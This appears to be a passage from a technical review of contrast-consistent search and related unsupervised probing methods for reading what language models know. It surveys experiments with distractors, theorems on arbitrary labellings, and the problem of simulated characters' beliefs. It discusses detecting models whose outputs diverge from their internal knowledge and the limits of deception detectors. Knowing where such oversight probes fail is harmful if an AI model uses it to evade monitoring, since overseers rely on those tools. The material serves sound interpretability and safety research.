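A probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for every text if the confidence loss were removed, or 0 for every text if the consistency loss were removed. The original confidence loss also unintentionally favors low outputs. The total loss is 1.45 when the probe outputs 0.9 for both texts, but only 0.65 when it outputs 0.1 for both. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this in their experiments.

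The probe's answer to a question is yes if the averaged reading ½(1 + p⁺ − p⁻) is above 0.5. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85, so the answer is yes. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that the average exceeds 0.5 exactly when the "Yes" text scores higher than the "No" text along the probe's direction. A probe using any direction, even a random one, will therefore accept one answer and reject the other.

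The first and last rows of the table have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy on the test set, which requires labels. They suggested that conjunctions could in principle identify the "true" end without labels, presumably because "A and B" is true less often than either A or B alone. Choosing the better end after the fact also means that no direction can score below 50%, which makes chance performance look better than it is.

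### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models that were public in 2022 on ten datasets covering review sentiment, text topics, reading comprehension and common sense. They balanced the labels in every dataset and ran CCS from ten random starts each time, keeping the probe with the lowest loss. The averages below exclude the model T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

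| Method | Uses labels in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly (zero-shot) | No | 62.8% |
| Zero-shot, adjusted to give each answer half the time | No | 67.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | No | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression on the same activations | Yes | 83.7% |

The gain of four points over the adjusted zero-shot answers was uneven across models. CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% for T5 but lowered it from 64.3% to 62.1% for RoBERTa. Its accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt as that of the zero-shot answers. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, so it had not just learned something specific to those reviews. The supervised result shows that the activations contained much more information about the right answers than CCS extracted.

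The more ambitious aim was to find what a model knows when its output is wrong. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt, hoping the models would imitate the mistakes. Most models were unaffected. UnifiedQA was the exception. Its adjusted zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

This looks like a probe reading knowledge that the model fails to express, but the result comes from only one model, and the wrong answers in the prompt may not be what lowered its accuracy. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that models behaved much the same when the preceding questions had correct answers, so the extra text may have hurt UnifiedQA only because it was unfamiliar. The result also depends on which activations the probe reads. CCS accuracy was stable on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which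 processes the question. On activations from the decoder, which produces the answer, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS would still find the right answers when the text contained another prominent feature. They compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means, which sorts data into clusters. Neither of these standard methods uses logical consistency. They applied PCA to the difference between the two activations in each pair. They trained each kind of probe from 50 random starts. Their largest model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

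The first experiment used film reviews, with contrast pairs that called the same review positive in one prompt and negative in the other. CCS, PCA and k-means all classified the reviews well with the ordinary prompts. Farquhar and colleagues then added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means instead sorted the prompts by their last word, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

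Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a direction that detected "Banana" would give them the same value and break the consistency condition. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that CCS could still learn to classify by the last word because the model may represent the combination of label and last word along a separate direction. Suppose the value along this direction is +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. The two texts in each pair then have exactly opposite values. Normalisation doesn't remove this feature, because its average over all the "positive" texts is zero. The resulting probe is perfectly consistent, but it classifies every "Banana" review as positive and every "Shed" review as negative.

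Real datasets rarely contain random words, so the second experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees, and included her opinion of the review, which was randomly chosen to be positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's actual sentiment poorly. For a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

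Farquhar and colleagues warn against concluding that the probes had found the model's representation of what Alice believes, since a probe that checked only whether two words match would produce the same result. If the prompt says "Alice thinks it is positive" and ends with "I think it is positive", the words match, and in the other half of the pair they don't. Matching the words is the same kind of combination as "positive" with "Banana", and it involves no representation of anyone's beliefs.

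The third experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the text being classified. The task was to identify the topic of a passage. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. On new passages about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes were accurate on other topics, so they had not failed in general. The other CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting point, answered correctly. PCA and k-means were mostly unaffected.

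This is the best evidence in the paper that CCS can find a simulated character's view, but it is also the least secure. Laurito and colleagues tried to reproduce it on three other models and failed, because ordinary CCS had high accuracy there. They did reproduce the effect of the random words. Alice's stated opinion also interfered with probes in several of their models, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had found.

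In a fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the instructions in the prompt. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One prompt asked whether an answer was true or false. Another added instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid popular myths, and a third attributed those instructions to a Professor Smith. The unsupervised probes were more accurate with the longer prompts, especially those found by PCA and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such details should not affect a method that detects knowledge.

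A similar experiment by Laurito and colleagues is evidence against the idea that the instructions changed what the model was working out and so created more knowledge to detect. They tested Mistral-7B on a different set of tricky claims. PCA scored 66% with the plain prompt and 79% with either longer one, while logistic regression, which used labels, scored 81% with all three. The information about truth was equally available each time, but with the plain prompt it was not the most prominent feature, so PCA missed it.

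### What the consistency loss contributes

If CCS worked because truth is unusually consistent, it should do much better than a method that ignores consistency. In the original experiments, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, and PCA on the differences within pairs averaged 70.1%. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out in 2023 that this suggests CCS gets most of its accuracy from the contrast pairs and little from its loss function.

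In a fifth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers that CCS and PCA gave to individual questions. If two methods are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. For every model and dataset tested, CCS and PCA agreed more often than they would if their errors were unrelated. This alone is weak evidence that they find the same thing, because any two reasonable methods will tend to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong.

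The mathematics explains the similarity better. Let x and y be the readings of the two texts in a pair after normalisation. PCA looks for the direction on which the average of (x − y)² is greatest, and

(x − y)² = x² + y² − 2xy.

As Laurito and colleagues explain, x² + y² is large when the readings are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The term −2xy is large when the readings have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Readings of 2 and −2 give a total of 16, whereas 2 and 2 give 0. PCA therefore favours consistent directions, though nobody designed it to. Using paired texts already builds in the consistency condition, so an explicit consistency loss adds little.

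Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS probes on a Llama 2 model using both terms of the loss, only the confidence term, or only the consistency term. They used 30 random starts for each and chose five datasets on which ordinary CCS works well.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
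| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

A probe trained on consistency alone, without the confidence term, performs poorly. The usual explanation is that it settles on the trivial answer of 0.5 for everything. Schouten and Bloem made two changes to block that solution, including fixing the length of the probe's vector, but accuracy stayed low. They conclude that the confidence term also pushes the probe towards directions along which activations vary a lot. Contrast pairs tend to make the feature that distinguishes the two texts one of those directions, so the probe finds that feature, whether it is truth or the match between a label and "Banana".

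The loss also doesn't single out one probe. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Fabien Roger constructed several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Roger calls the research direction promising but says people often got carried away with its results. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that arbitrary features of the questions can satisfy the loss as well as knowledge does.

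### Attempted repairs

One response was to change what the probe optimises. Fry and colleagues suspected that CCS was really balancing two quantities: how far apart the two readings in a pair are, and how far their midpoint is from zero. They wrote this down as a new loss,

L = (λ − 1)D + λM,

where D is the average of (x − y)², M is the average of (x + y)², and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. With one choice of λ, the new loss found directions quite close to those of CCS. With a better choice, it averaged 75.6% across several models and datasets, against 71.1% for CCS and 73.1% for PCA. However, they used labels to choose λ, so the improvement was not truly unsupervised. Random directions averaged 63.9% in the same experiments, which makes all of these results less impressive than they would be if chance were 50%.

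Fry and colleagues also found that the readings don't behave like probabilities. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, a CCS probe on UnifiedQA's encoder gave confident readings but was right 52.3% of the time, while a probe on the decoder gave readings clustered around 0.5 but was right 97.8% of the time. If these were the model's credences, it would be most confident where it was guessing. So the readings are not credences, even though training pushes them to sum to 1 as probabilities would.

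Schouten and Bloem kept the idea of consistency but measured it differently. Suppose that the two readings in a pair are 0.02 and 0.01 before the probe converts them to values between 0 and 1. They become 0.505 and 0.5025, which sum almost exactly to 1, although the original readings have the same sign and are not opposite at all. The consistency loss is tiny simply because the activations hardly vary along that direction. Schouten and Bloem therefore compare the sum of the two readings with their size. One version of their measure is

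average of (x + y)² / average of (x² + y²).

This ratio is 0 for perfectly opposite readings and 2 for identical ones. For 0.02 and 0.01 it is 0.0009/0.0005 = 1.8, so the pair correctly counts as inconsistent. Finding the direction with the lowest ratio is an eigenvalue problem, a standard problem in linear algebra that can be solved exactly and without a random starting point. The resulting probes matched CCS almost exactly wherever CCS was reliable.

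The solution also ranks every other direction by how consistent it is, which helps to diagnose failures. One direction stood out clearly on Amazon reviews, and two did on COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects. CCS usually did no better than guessing on COPA, where the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. In a question about a host who served dinner to his guests, it gave opposite readings to "His guests went hungry" and "His guests were gracious". The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. The truth direction was therefore less consistent than the sentiment direction, and a researcher without labels could not have told from the ranking which to choose.

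Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, first averages the two activations in each pair. One text is true and the other false, so the average should contain little information about which is which, but it still contains whatever the texts share, such as the word "Banana". The method sorts these averages into clusters and normalises the activations within each cluster. Every "positive" text in the "Banana" cluster has a value of +1 along the distracting direction, so subtracting their average leaves zero.

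| Test on Mistral-7B | CCS | CCS with cluster normalisation | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Plain true-or-false prompt | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| Professor Smith prompt | 76% | 76% | 81% |

Cluster normalisation recovered much of the lost accuracy when the distraction was text shared by only some of the prompts. It did not reduce the effect of the instructions, which were the same for every question in a set and so could not form clusters. Laurito and colleagues say that their method doesn't distinguish what a model knows from what it represents a simulated character as knowing. A character whose views depend on the content of each question would be much harder to remove than a random word.

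### Coherence across a whole set of answers

The negation condition compares only two texts at a time. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) instead look for a whole set of labels that fit together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, uses the probabilities a model gives to possible answers rather than its activations, so it doesn't produce a probe. But it does test whether a richer kind of coherence succeeds where negation consistency failed.

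The method scores a set of true-or-false labels by

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

To calculate mutual predictability, the researchers hide each label in turn, show the model all the other labelled examples, and take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. The score is the sum of these logarithms, and it is high if the labels all seem to follow one rule that the model can recognise. The check for contradictions catches labels that mark two different answers to the same maths problem as correct, or that rate response A better than response B and also B better than A.

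Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and improves them step by step. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps the change even if the score falls, which helps it escape bad starting points, but it does this less often as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model, or continue its training, on the final labels.

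| Task | CCS | Internal Coherence Maximization | Fine-tuning on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgment for each pair) |

These results are far better than those of CCS and close to those from training on correct labels. Part of the gap with CCS may come from fine-tuning, since CCS leaves the model unchanged and fits only a small probe.

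Contradictions have little effect on the score. Wen and colleagues usually start with α = 50, so raising the probability of a single label from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 29 points, assuming natural logarithms, while removing a contradiction adds only one or two. They found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so the method repairs them separately.

Wen and colleagues also ran the method without logical consistency. The results were only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but when the task was to choose between two responses, the method almost always gave every example the same label, which made the labels very predictable but uninformative. They conclude that the method works mainly because of mutual predictability, and that logical consistency mostly serves to prevent such uniform labeling. They add that mutual predictability probably enforces subtler forms of consistency that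 nobody has written down as rules, so coherence in a broad sense may matter more than the experiment suggests.

Neither part of the score depends on truth, and the method finds whichever rule in the examples is most salient to the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model does not rate poems higher for mentioning the sun. They say the method works only for concepts that are salient to the model, and the distractor experiments showed the same limit for CCS.

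Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical account of why such methods can raise accuracy at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability according to the model, which is the sum

log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ given a₁) + log P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

Internal Coherence Maximization uses a close variant in which each answer depends on all the others. Qiu and colleagues show that searching for coherent answers amounts to preferring sets of answers that are easy to compress, given what the model already expects. This improves accuracy when the model's expectations closely approximate the process that produced the correct answers. The "supervision" therefore comes from the model's original training data, so a misconception that ran consistently through those data could produce very coherent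 answers that are wrong.

### Harder tests

Most of these successes come from datasets that suit the methods. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built less convenient datasets for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, and used them to test CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models. Instead of Internal Coherence Maximization they used bootstrapping, a similar method that needs less compute and repeatedly shows a model its own earlier answers as examples. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had developed bootstrapping in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* to find out which parts of Internal Coherence Maximization matter. Canavan and colleagues report that the two methods produce labels of similar accuracy.

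They first applied the idea of the distractor experiments to less artificial features. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. In another test, the methods had to classify political statements as factually correct or incorrect. Almost all of them produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts, even though the question in the prompt was about the facts. Only methods that combined many PCA directions avoided this.

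The second problem is imbalance between true and false examples. In the invented numbers above, normalisation worked because half of the "Yes" texts were true. If the right answer to every question were yes, every "Yes" text would read 12, the average would also be 12, and subtracting it would leave zero. The post *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* showed that such an imbalance can stop CCS from working. It also noted that Burns and colleagues had used only balanced datasets, which take some knowledge of the labels to build. Canavan and colleagues found the expected drop in performance when they trained CCS and PCA only on correct maths solutions. But training only on incorrect solutions did no harm, which the argument about averages can't explain.

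Imbalance matters in practice because the things people most want to detect are often rare. Canavan and colleagues tried to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random safe example above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. No unsupervised method exceeded 0.75. A probe trained on labeled examples of simple number comparisons reached 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one.

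The third test mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling ones to the politics. If both sets of scores were equally extreme, the maths would account for 50% of the variation, and no method trained without labels for the task got above 60%. The mixture is artificial, as Canavan and colleagues admit, and some methods partly learned to tell maths from politics. The CCS loss, though, encourages overconfidence. If the model has no view on a question, the two readings should both be 0.5, but that pair has a confidence loss of 0.25.

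## What a consistency constraint can single out

Contrast-consistent search sometimes found a random word or a character's opinion instead of the truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems that make these failures unsurprising. Any yes-or-no property of the questions, however arbitrary, can satisfy the method's loss as well as truth does. Richer logical constraints exclude more of these properties, but they can't distinguish a model's beliefs from every other coherent set of answers.

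### Two theorems about contrast pairs

The loss for a contrast pair is zero when the two readings sum to 1 and one of them is 0. Take any property g that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. Build a probe that reads g for the "Yes" text and 1 − g for the "No" text. The consistency term is then

[g − (1 − (1 − g))]² = (g − g)² = 0.

The confidence term, min(g, 1 − g)², is also 0 because either g or 1 − g is 0. The averaged reading is ½(1 + g − (1 − g)) = g, so the probe's answers match the chosen property exactly. This is the first theorem. In the example below, a coin toss determines g.

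| Question | Right answer | g | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Rome in Italy? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Rome in Norway? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This probe's answers place Paris in Spain and not in France, yet its loss is the lowest possible. All 16 ways of answering the four questions have this same loss, but only one gets all four right.

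The example is idealised, because the function σ never outputs exactly 0 or 1. The second theorem covers outputs between 0 and 1. It uses Farquhar and colleagues' corrected loss, in which the confidence term is min{p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻}². Given any probe and any set of answers, we can replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one. The new probe gives all the chosen answers and has the same loss.

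If the original readings for "Is Paris in France?" are 0.9 and 0.2, the replacements are 0.1 and 0.8. The old pair sums to 1.1 and the new pair to 0.9, so both miss 1 by 0.1 and have a consistency loss of 0.01. The confidence term takes the smallest of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8 in both cases, so it doesn't change either. But the averaged reading falls from 0.85 to 0.15, which changes the answer from yes to no. For any readings, the replacement leaves both terms unchanged, and it reverses the answer unless the average is exactly 0.5.

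Both theorems prove only that such probes exist. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a linear probe may be unable to express the arbitrary labelling, and that even if one can, training may not find it. The low-loss probe that training finds depends on the prompt, the model and the optimisation method. Contrast-consistent search may therefore still succeed, but the theorems show that any success has to come from something other than the loss, such as truth being prominent in the activations.

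### What a linear probe can express

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, so it can't simply reverse its readings on hand-picked questions. But with enough weights, it can fit any labelling of its training texts.

Suppose the activations h₁, …, hₙ are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Then for any target scores t₁, …, tₙ there is a vector w with w · hᵢ = tᵢ for every i. If H is the matrix with the activations as its rows, one solution is

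w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹t.

The inverse exists because the rows are linearly independent. For example, if the activations are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the vector (3, −6) gives them scores of 3 and −3, the vector (−3, 6) gives −3 and 3, and the vector (3, 0) gives 3 to both.

For contrast pairs, the target can be 3 for the text that is true under the chosen labelling and −3 for the other. The readings are then 0.95 and 0.05, with a loss of about 0.002, and a longer vector in the same direction brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Normalisation excludes only the labellings in which every question has the same answer, because it forces the scores of the "Yes" texts to add up to zero. Under any other labelling, the positive and negative scores can cancel out.

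Each activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 numbers, so the activations of up to 4,096 texts, or 2,048 contrast pairs, can be linearly independent. Beyond that point, the share of possible labellings that a direction can separate shrinks gradually. It is still exactly half when there are twice as many activations as dimensions and the activations have no special alignment.

This argument covers only the texts used in fitting. A probe fitted to coin tosses would do no better than chance on new questions, so a held-out test excludes most of these labellings, leaving those that follow some rule the activations encode. Researchers can also measure how much a probe can memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang created control tasks with random labels, which by design only the probe could learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026)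 defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 95% on truth and 90% on random labels would have a selectivity of five points, and its high accuracy would be poor evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy at identifying parts of speech.

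Selectivity doesn't help rule out rival features that the model does encode. The probe that detected "Banana" could be highly selective, because the word was in the prompt.

Accidental matches are more common in larger models. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a target property grows with model size. When Gröger and colleagues controlled for this growth in studies comparing the internal geometry of different models, many of the reported similarities disappeared. Researchers therefore need to compare a good match between a probe and some structure in the world with what chance would produce in a model of the same size.

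### Counting the coherent alternatives

Contrast pairs test only negation. Adding tests for conjunction, disjunction and every other rule of logic excludes many candidates, but it is easy to underestimate how many remain.

Two sentences are logically independent if neither the truth nor the falsity of one determines whether the other is true. "Paris is in France" (A) and "Proust was a French author" (B) are independent. There are four ways to assign them truth values, and each determines the truth value of every compound sentence built from them.

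| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows satisfy every rule for "not", "and" and "or". No number of compound sentences built from A and B can exclude a row, because each compound's value follows from the values of A and B. With n independent sentences there are 2ⁿ consistent assignments, or about a million for 20 sentences and about 10³⁰ for 100. Only one of them matches the truth, and at most one matches what the model believes.

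Conjunction tests can exclude some probes that negation tests can't, and can therefore show which end of a direction means "true". A probe that assigns 0 to every true sentence and 1 to every false one passes any negation test. But suppose A is true and B is false. The reversed probe assigns 0 to A and 1 to "A and B", which violates the rule that a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts.

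Logical relations between the basic sentences reduce the count further. "Paris is in northern France" entails "Paris is in France", so only three of the four assignments to that pair are possible. Wen and colleagues give an example with two pairs of statements. One pair says that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the other makes similar opposing claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. The four statements have 16 possible labellings, and requiring exactly one of each pair to be true leaves four. Logical consistency can't narrow these down further, so their method picks the labelling whose labels the model can most easily predict from one another.

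Known labels rule out more assignments here than logical rules do. Each label on an independent sentence halves the number of assignments, so k labels reduce 2ⁿ assignments to 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. But the labels come from what researchers know, and consistency tests were supposed to avoid relying on that.

With credences instead of truth values, there are infinitely many candidates. For example, weighting the four rows by 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 and averaging each column gives 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B, 0.2 for "not A", 0.6 for "A and B", and 0.9 for "A or B". Any such weighted average obeys the probability axioms, because the axioms hold in every row and averaging preserves them. Conversely, any credences that obey the axioms are a weighted average of the rows. Kaarel Hänni, writing for a team of researchers, defines a coherent assignment of probabilities as one that comes from a distribution over complete, consistent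 ways the world could be, which here are the four rows.

"True in this story" therefore passes. A consistent novel that settled every question would be a single row of the table, and one that left some questions open could be a mixture of the rows compatible with it. "Believed by this group" can also pass, depending on how a feature measures it. "Most people believe it" can fail on conjunction, but the share of people who believe it can't, as long as each person is consistent and has an opinion on every sentence. In the earlier example of three people, one accepts both A and B, one accepts only A and one accepts only B, so the shares are 2/3 for A, 2/3 for B, 1/3 for "A and B" and 1 for "A or B". These shares are the averages of three rows of the table, so they satisfy all the axioms.

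### Constraints that a probe can't break

Some constraints exclude nothing, because every probe of a certain form satisfies them. A pass is then evidence only about the probe's form.

A probe that gives each item one score satisfies transitivity automatically, even if the scores are random. A probe that compares two cities at a time can do the same, though less obviously. If it subtracts one city's activation from the other's and projects the difference onto w, the result is w · h₁ − w · h₂, the difference between two scores.

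Transitivity is a demanding test if a probe can judge each comparison independently of the others. Three cities give three comparisons and eight possible sets of answers, two of which are cycles and fail. Ten cities give 45 comparisons and about 3.5 × 10¹³ possible sets of answers, of which only 3,628,800 are transitive, so random answers would pass about once in ten million attempts. But every ranking of the ten cities passes, including alphabetical order and order by how often their names appear in newspapers. Passing is therefore strong evidence that the probe reads some ranking, but not that it reads population.

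Distances between decoded coordinates are always symmetric, and they always satisfy the triangle inequality because the length of a sum of vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths. They can fail the requirement that only identical places have zero distance, because a probe that reduces 4,096 numbers to two can put different cities at the same point. Whether the triangle inequality is guaranteed also depends on how the researcher defines distance. Hänni describes a probe for grammar that fits squared distances between words to the number of steps between them in a sentence's grammatical tree. Squared distances can break the triangle inequality, so the inequality does test a probe that reads distance this way. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from end to end is 4, but the squared distances between neighboring points add up to only 2.

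The averaged readings for a contrast pair are negation-symmetric, meaning they sum to 1, whatever the raw readings are. If a probe gives 0.9 to both "Yes" and "No", the averaged reading is 0.5 for each answer. The contradiction appears only in the raw readings, so a negation test should use those.

### Finding concepts by their relations

Hänni offers a general framework that includes contrast-consistent search as one case. Researchers list the relations a concept should satisfy, then look for a feature of the model that satisfies them. The idea resembles Ramsification, a philosophical method named after Frank Ramsey for giving meaning to the new terms in a theory. Suppose that, according to a theory, electrons have charge, things with charge tickle people, and electrons cause lightning. "Electron" and "charge" then refer to whatever makes these statements as close to true as possible, so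 neither word has to be defined beforehand.

To apply this to a model, a researcher writes each relation as an equation and penalises features that break it. Negation gives the consistency loss. Modus ponens, the rule that P and "if P then Q" together imply Q, gives

min{t(P), t(if P then Q), 1 − t(Q)} = 0,

where t is the candidate feature's reading. If t is 0.9 for P, 0.9 for "if P then Q" and 0.3 for Q, the left side is 0.7, and its square, 0.49, is the penalty. The total loss is a weighted sum of such penalties. A known label can be one of the relations, so Hänni places supervised and unsupervised probes on a single scale, according to how many conditions the researcher supplies. A concept that a few conditions are enough to identify must be very natural for the model, whereas one that requires thousands of labels need not be.

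The number of relations has to be a compromise. With too few, the search finds something other than the model's credences. For example, requiring the values for a sentence and its negation to sum to 1 doesn't determine the numerical value of a credence. Suppose a feature equals p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the credence. It turns 0.8 into 0.94 and 0.2 into 0.06, so the values for a sentence and its negation still sum to 1. The distortion becomes detectable with a further rule that the values for three sentences must sum to 1 if exactly one of them is true. If each has a credence of 1/3, the feature is 0.2 for each, and the total is only 0.6.

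If the search imposes too many relations, the model may contain nothing that satisfies them all. People who impose the rules of probability assume that the model organises its beliefs that way and understands logical words as they do. Hänni notes that "P and Q", "P implies Q" and "supposing P, Q" are hard to keep apart in ordinary English, so a model could break a rule about implication only because it read "if" differently. Hänni suggests starting with sentences that use "and" or "or" about simple matters, such as whether a famous building's height lies between two values.

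Adding relations doesn't always rule out the wrong features. If a feature represents how much a model values an outcome, its value for a gamble should be the average of its values for the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. But the expected value of any quantity, such as rainfall, also has this property. Similarly, someone might look for energy in a model of a physical system by searching for a quantity that stays constant over time but differs between systems. Momentum also meets these conditions, as does any weighted sum of energy and momentum.

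Hänni's condition for success is that the target must be roughly the most natural feature that satisfies the relations. Logic can't guarantee that, since it depends on what the model has learned. The post proposes experiments but reports no new results. Canavan and colleagues later combined labels with consistency by training a probe on the sum of the contrast-consistent search loss and a supervised loss on easy, labelled examples. Their combined methods sometimes helped, but not reliably. They didn't test richer consistency conditions, so their results don't show how well Hänni's longer lists of relations would work.

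Landau and Keren connect this difficulty to an older debate about representation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what makes a mental state represent dogs if horses also trigger it in poor light. A record of what triggers the state fits "dog" and "dog, or horse in poor light" equally well. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren argue that matching structure can't solve it, and that researchers also need to know how the rest of the system uses the state. The same problem arises for a truth probe, whose readings might fit "true" and "true, or widely repeated" equally well. Adding logical rules excludes interpretations that break them, but researchers need evidence about use to choose among the coherent ones.

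### Simulated characters

Farquhar and colleagues consider a more hopeful reply, which they credit to Burns. Perhaps only a few features in a model behave like beliefs, in which case researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own beliefs.

One way to choose between features could be to pick the most consistent one. A model uses its own picture of the world for many purposes, so removing contradictions from it should often help. Working out every consequence of a false assumption takes as much computation and is useful less often. People also seem to find it easier to tell the truth consistently than to maintain an equally complicated lie. If this holds for models, and more capable models are more consistent, then the feature that best obeys modus ponens and the other rules might represent the model's own beliefs. Another way to choose is to test the features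 on questions that no human can answer. A feature that represents what people would say should be near 0.5 on these questions, while one that represents the model's beliefs should be near 0 or 1 if the model knows the answer.

The main objection is that a model can represent the beliefs of other people, real or fictional, and their beliefs are coherent too. Farquhar and colleagues argue that representing these beliefs would help a model predict internet text, where the next word often depends on the writer's politics, culture or superstitions. They expect models to have many such features. Because these features also satisfy the consistency properties of belief, a probe trained with more of those properties in its loss could still find someone else's beliefs instead of the model's. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* provides some support, since a direction for what people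 of a past era believed was nearly at right angles to the truth direction.

A character who shares all the model's beliefs except one, and has worked out the consequences, would be as coherent as the model. The hope that a model's own beliefs are the most consistent therefore doesn't fully answer the objection. The character also isn't necessarily less informed. A model could simulate an expert who knows more than any human, and that expert would give confident answers where people would assign a probability of 0.5. A model's own beliefs are also unlikely to be perfectly coherent across a large set of sentences, because deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

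The objection, however, assumes that models represent characters' beliefs in considerable detail. To predict what a character says next, a model may need only a rough representation of the character's opinions that leaves out what they imply. Such a representation could easily fail a test on conjunctions or implications. The opinion experiments don't settle this, because a probe that only checked whether two words matched would explain their clearest result. The objection is strongest for capable models, because they can simulate people thoroughly and doing so would help them predict text.

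Even a perfect test of coherence would not settle what counts as the model's own belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that in a neutral context it is fairly easy to define belief as a disposition to answer consistently. If a prompt gives the model a persona and its answers change, the model may be lying, its beliefs may have changed, or it may be acting a part with no intent to deceive. The persona's answers could be equally coherent in all three cases.

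### How much a pass is worth

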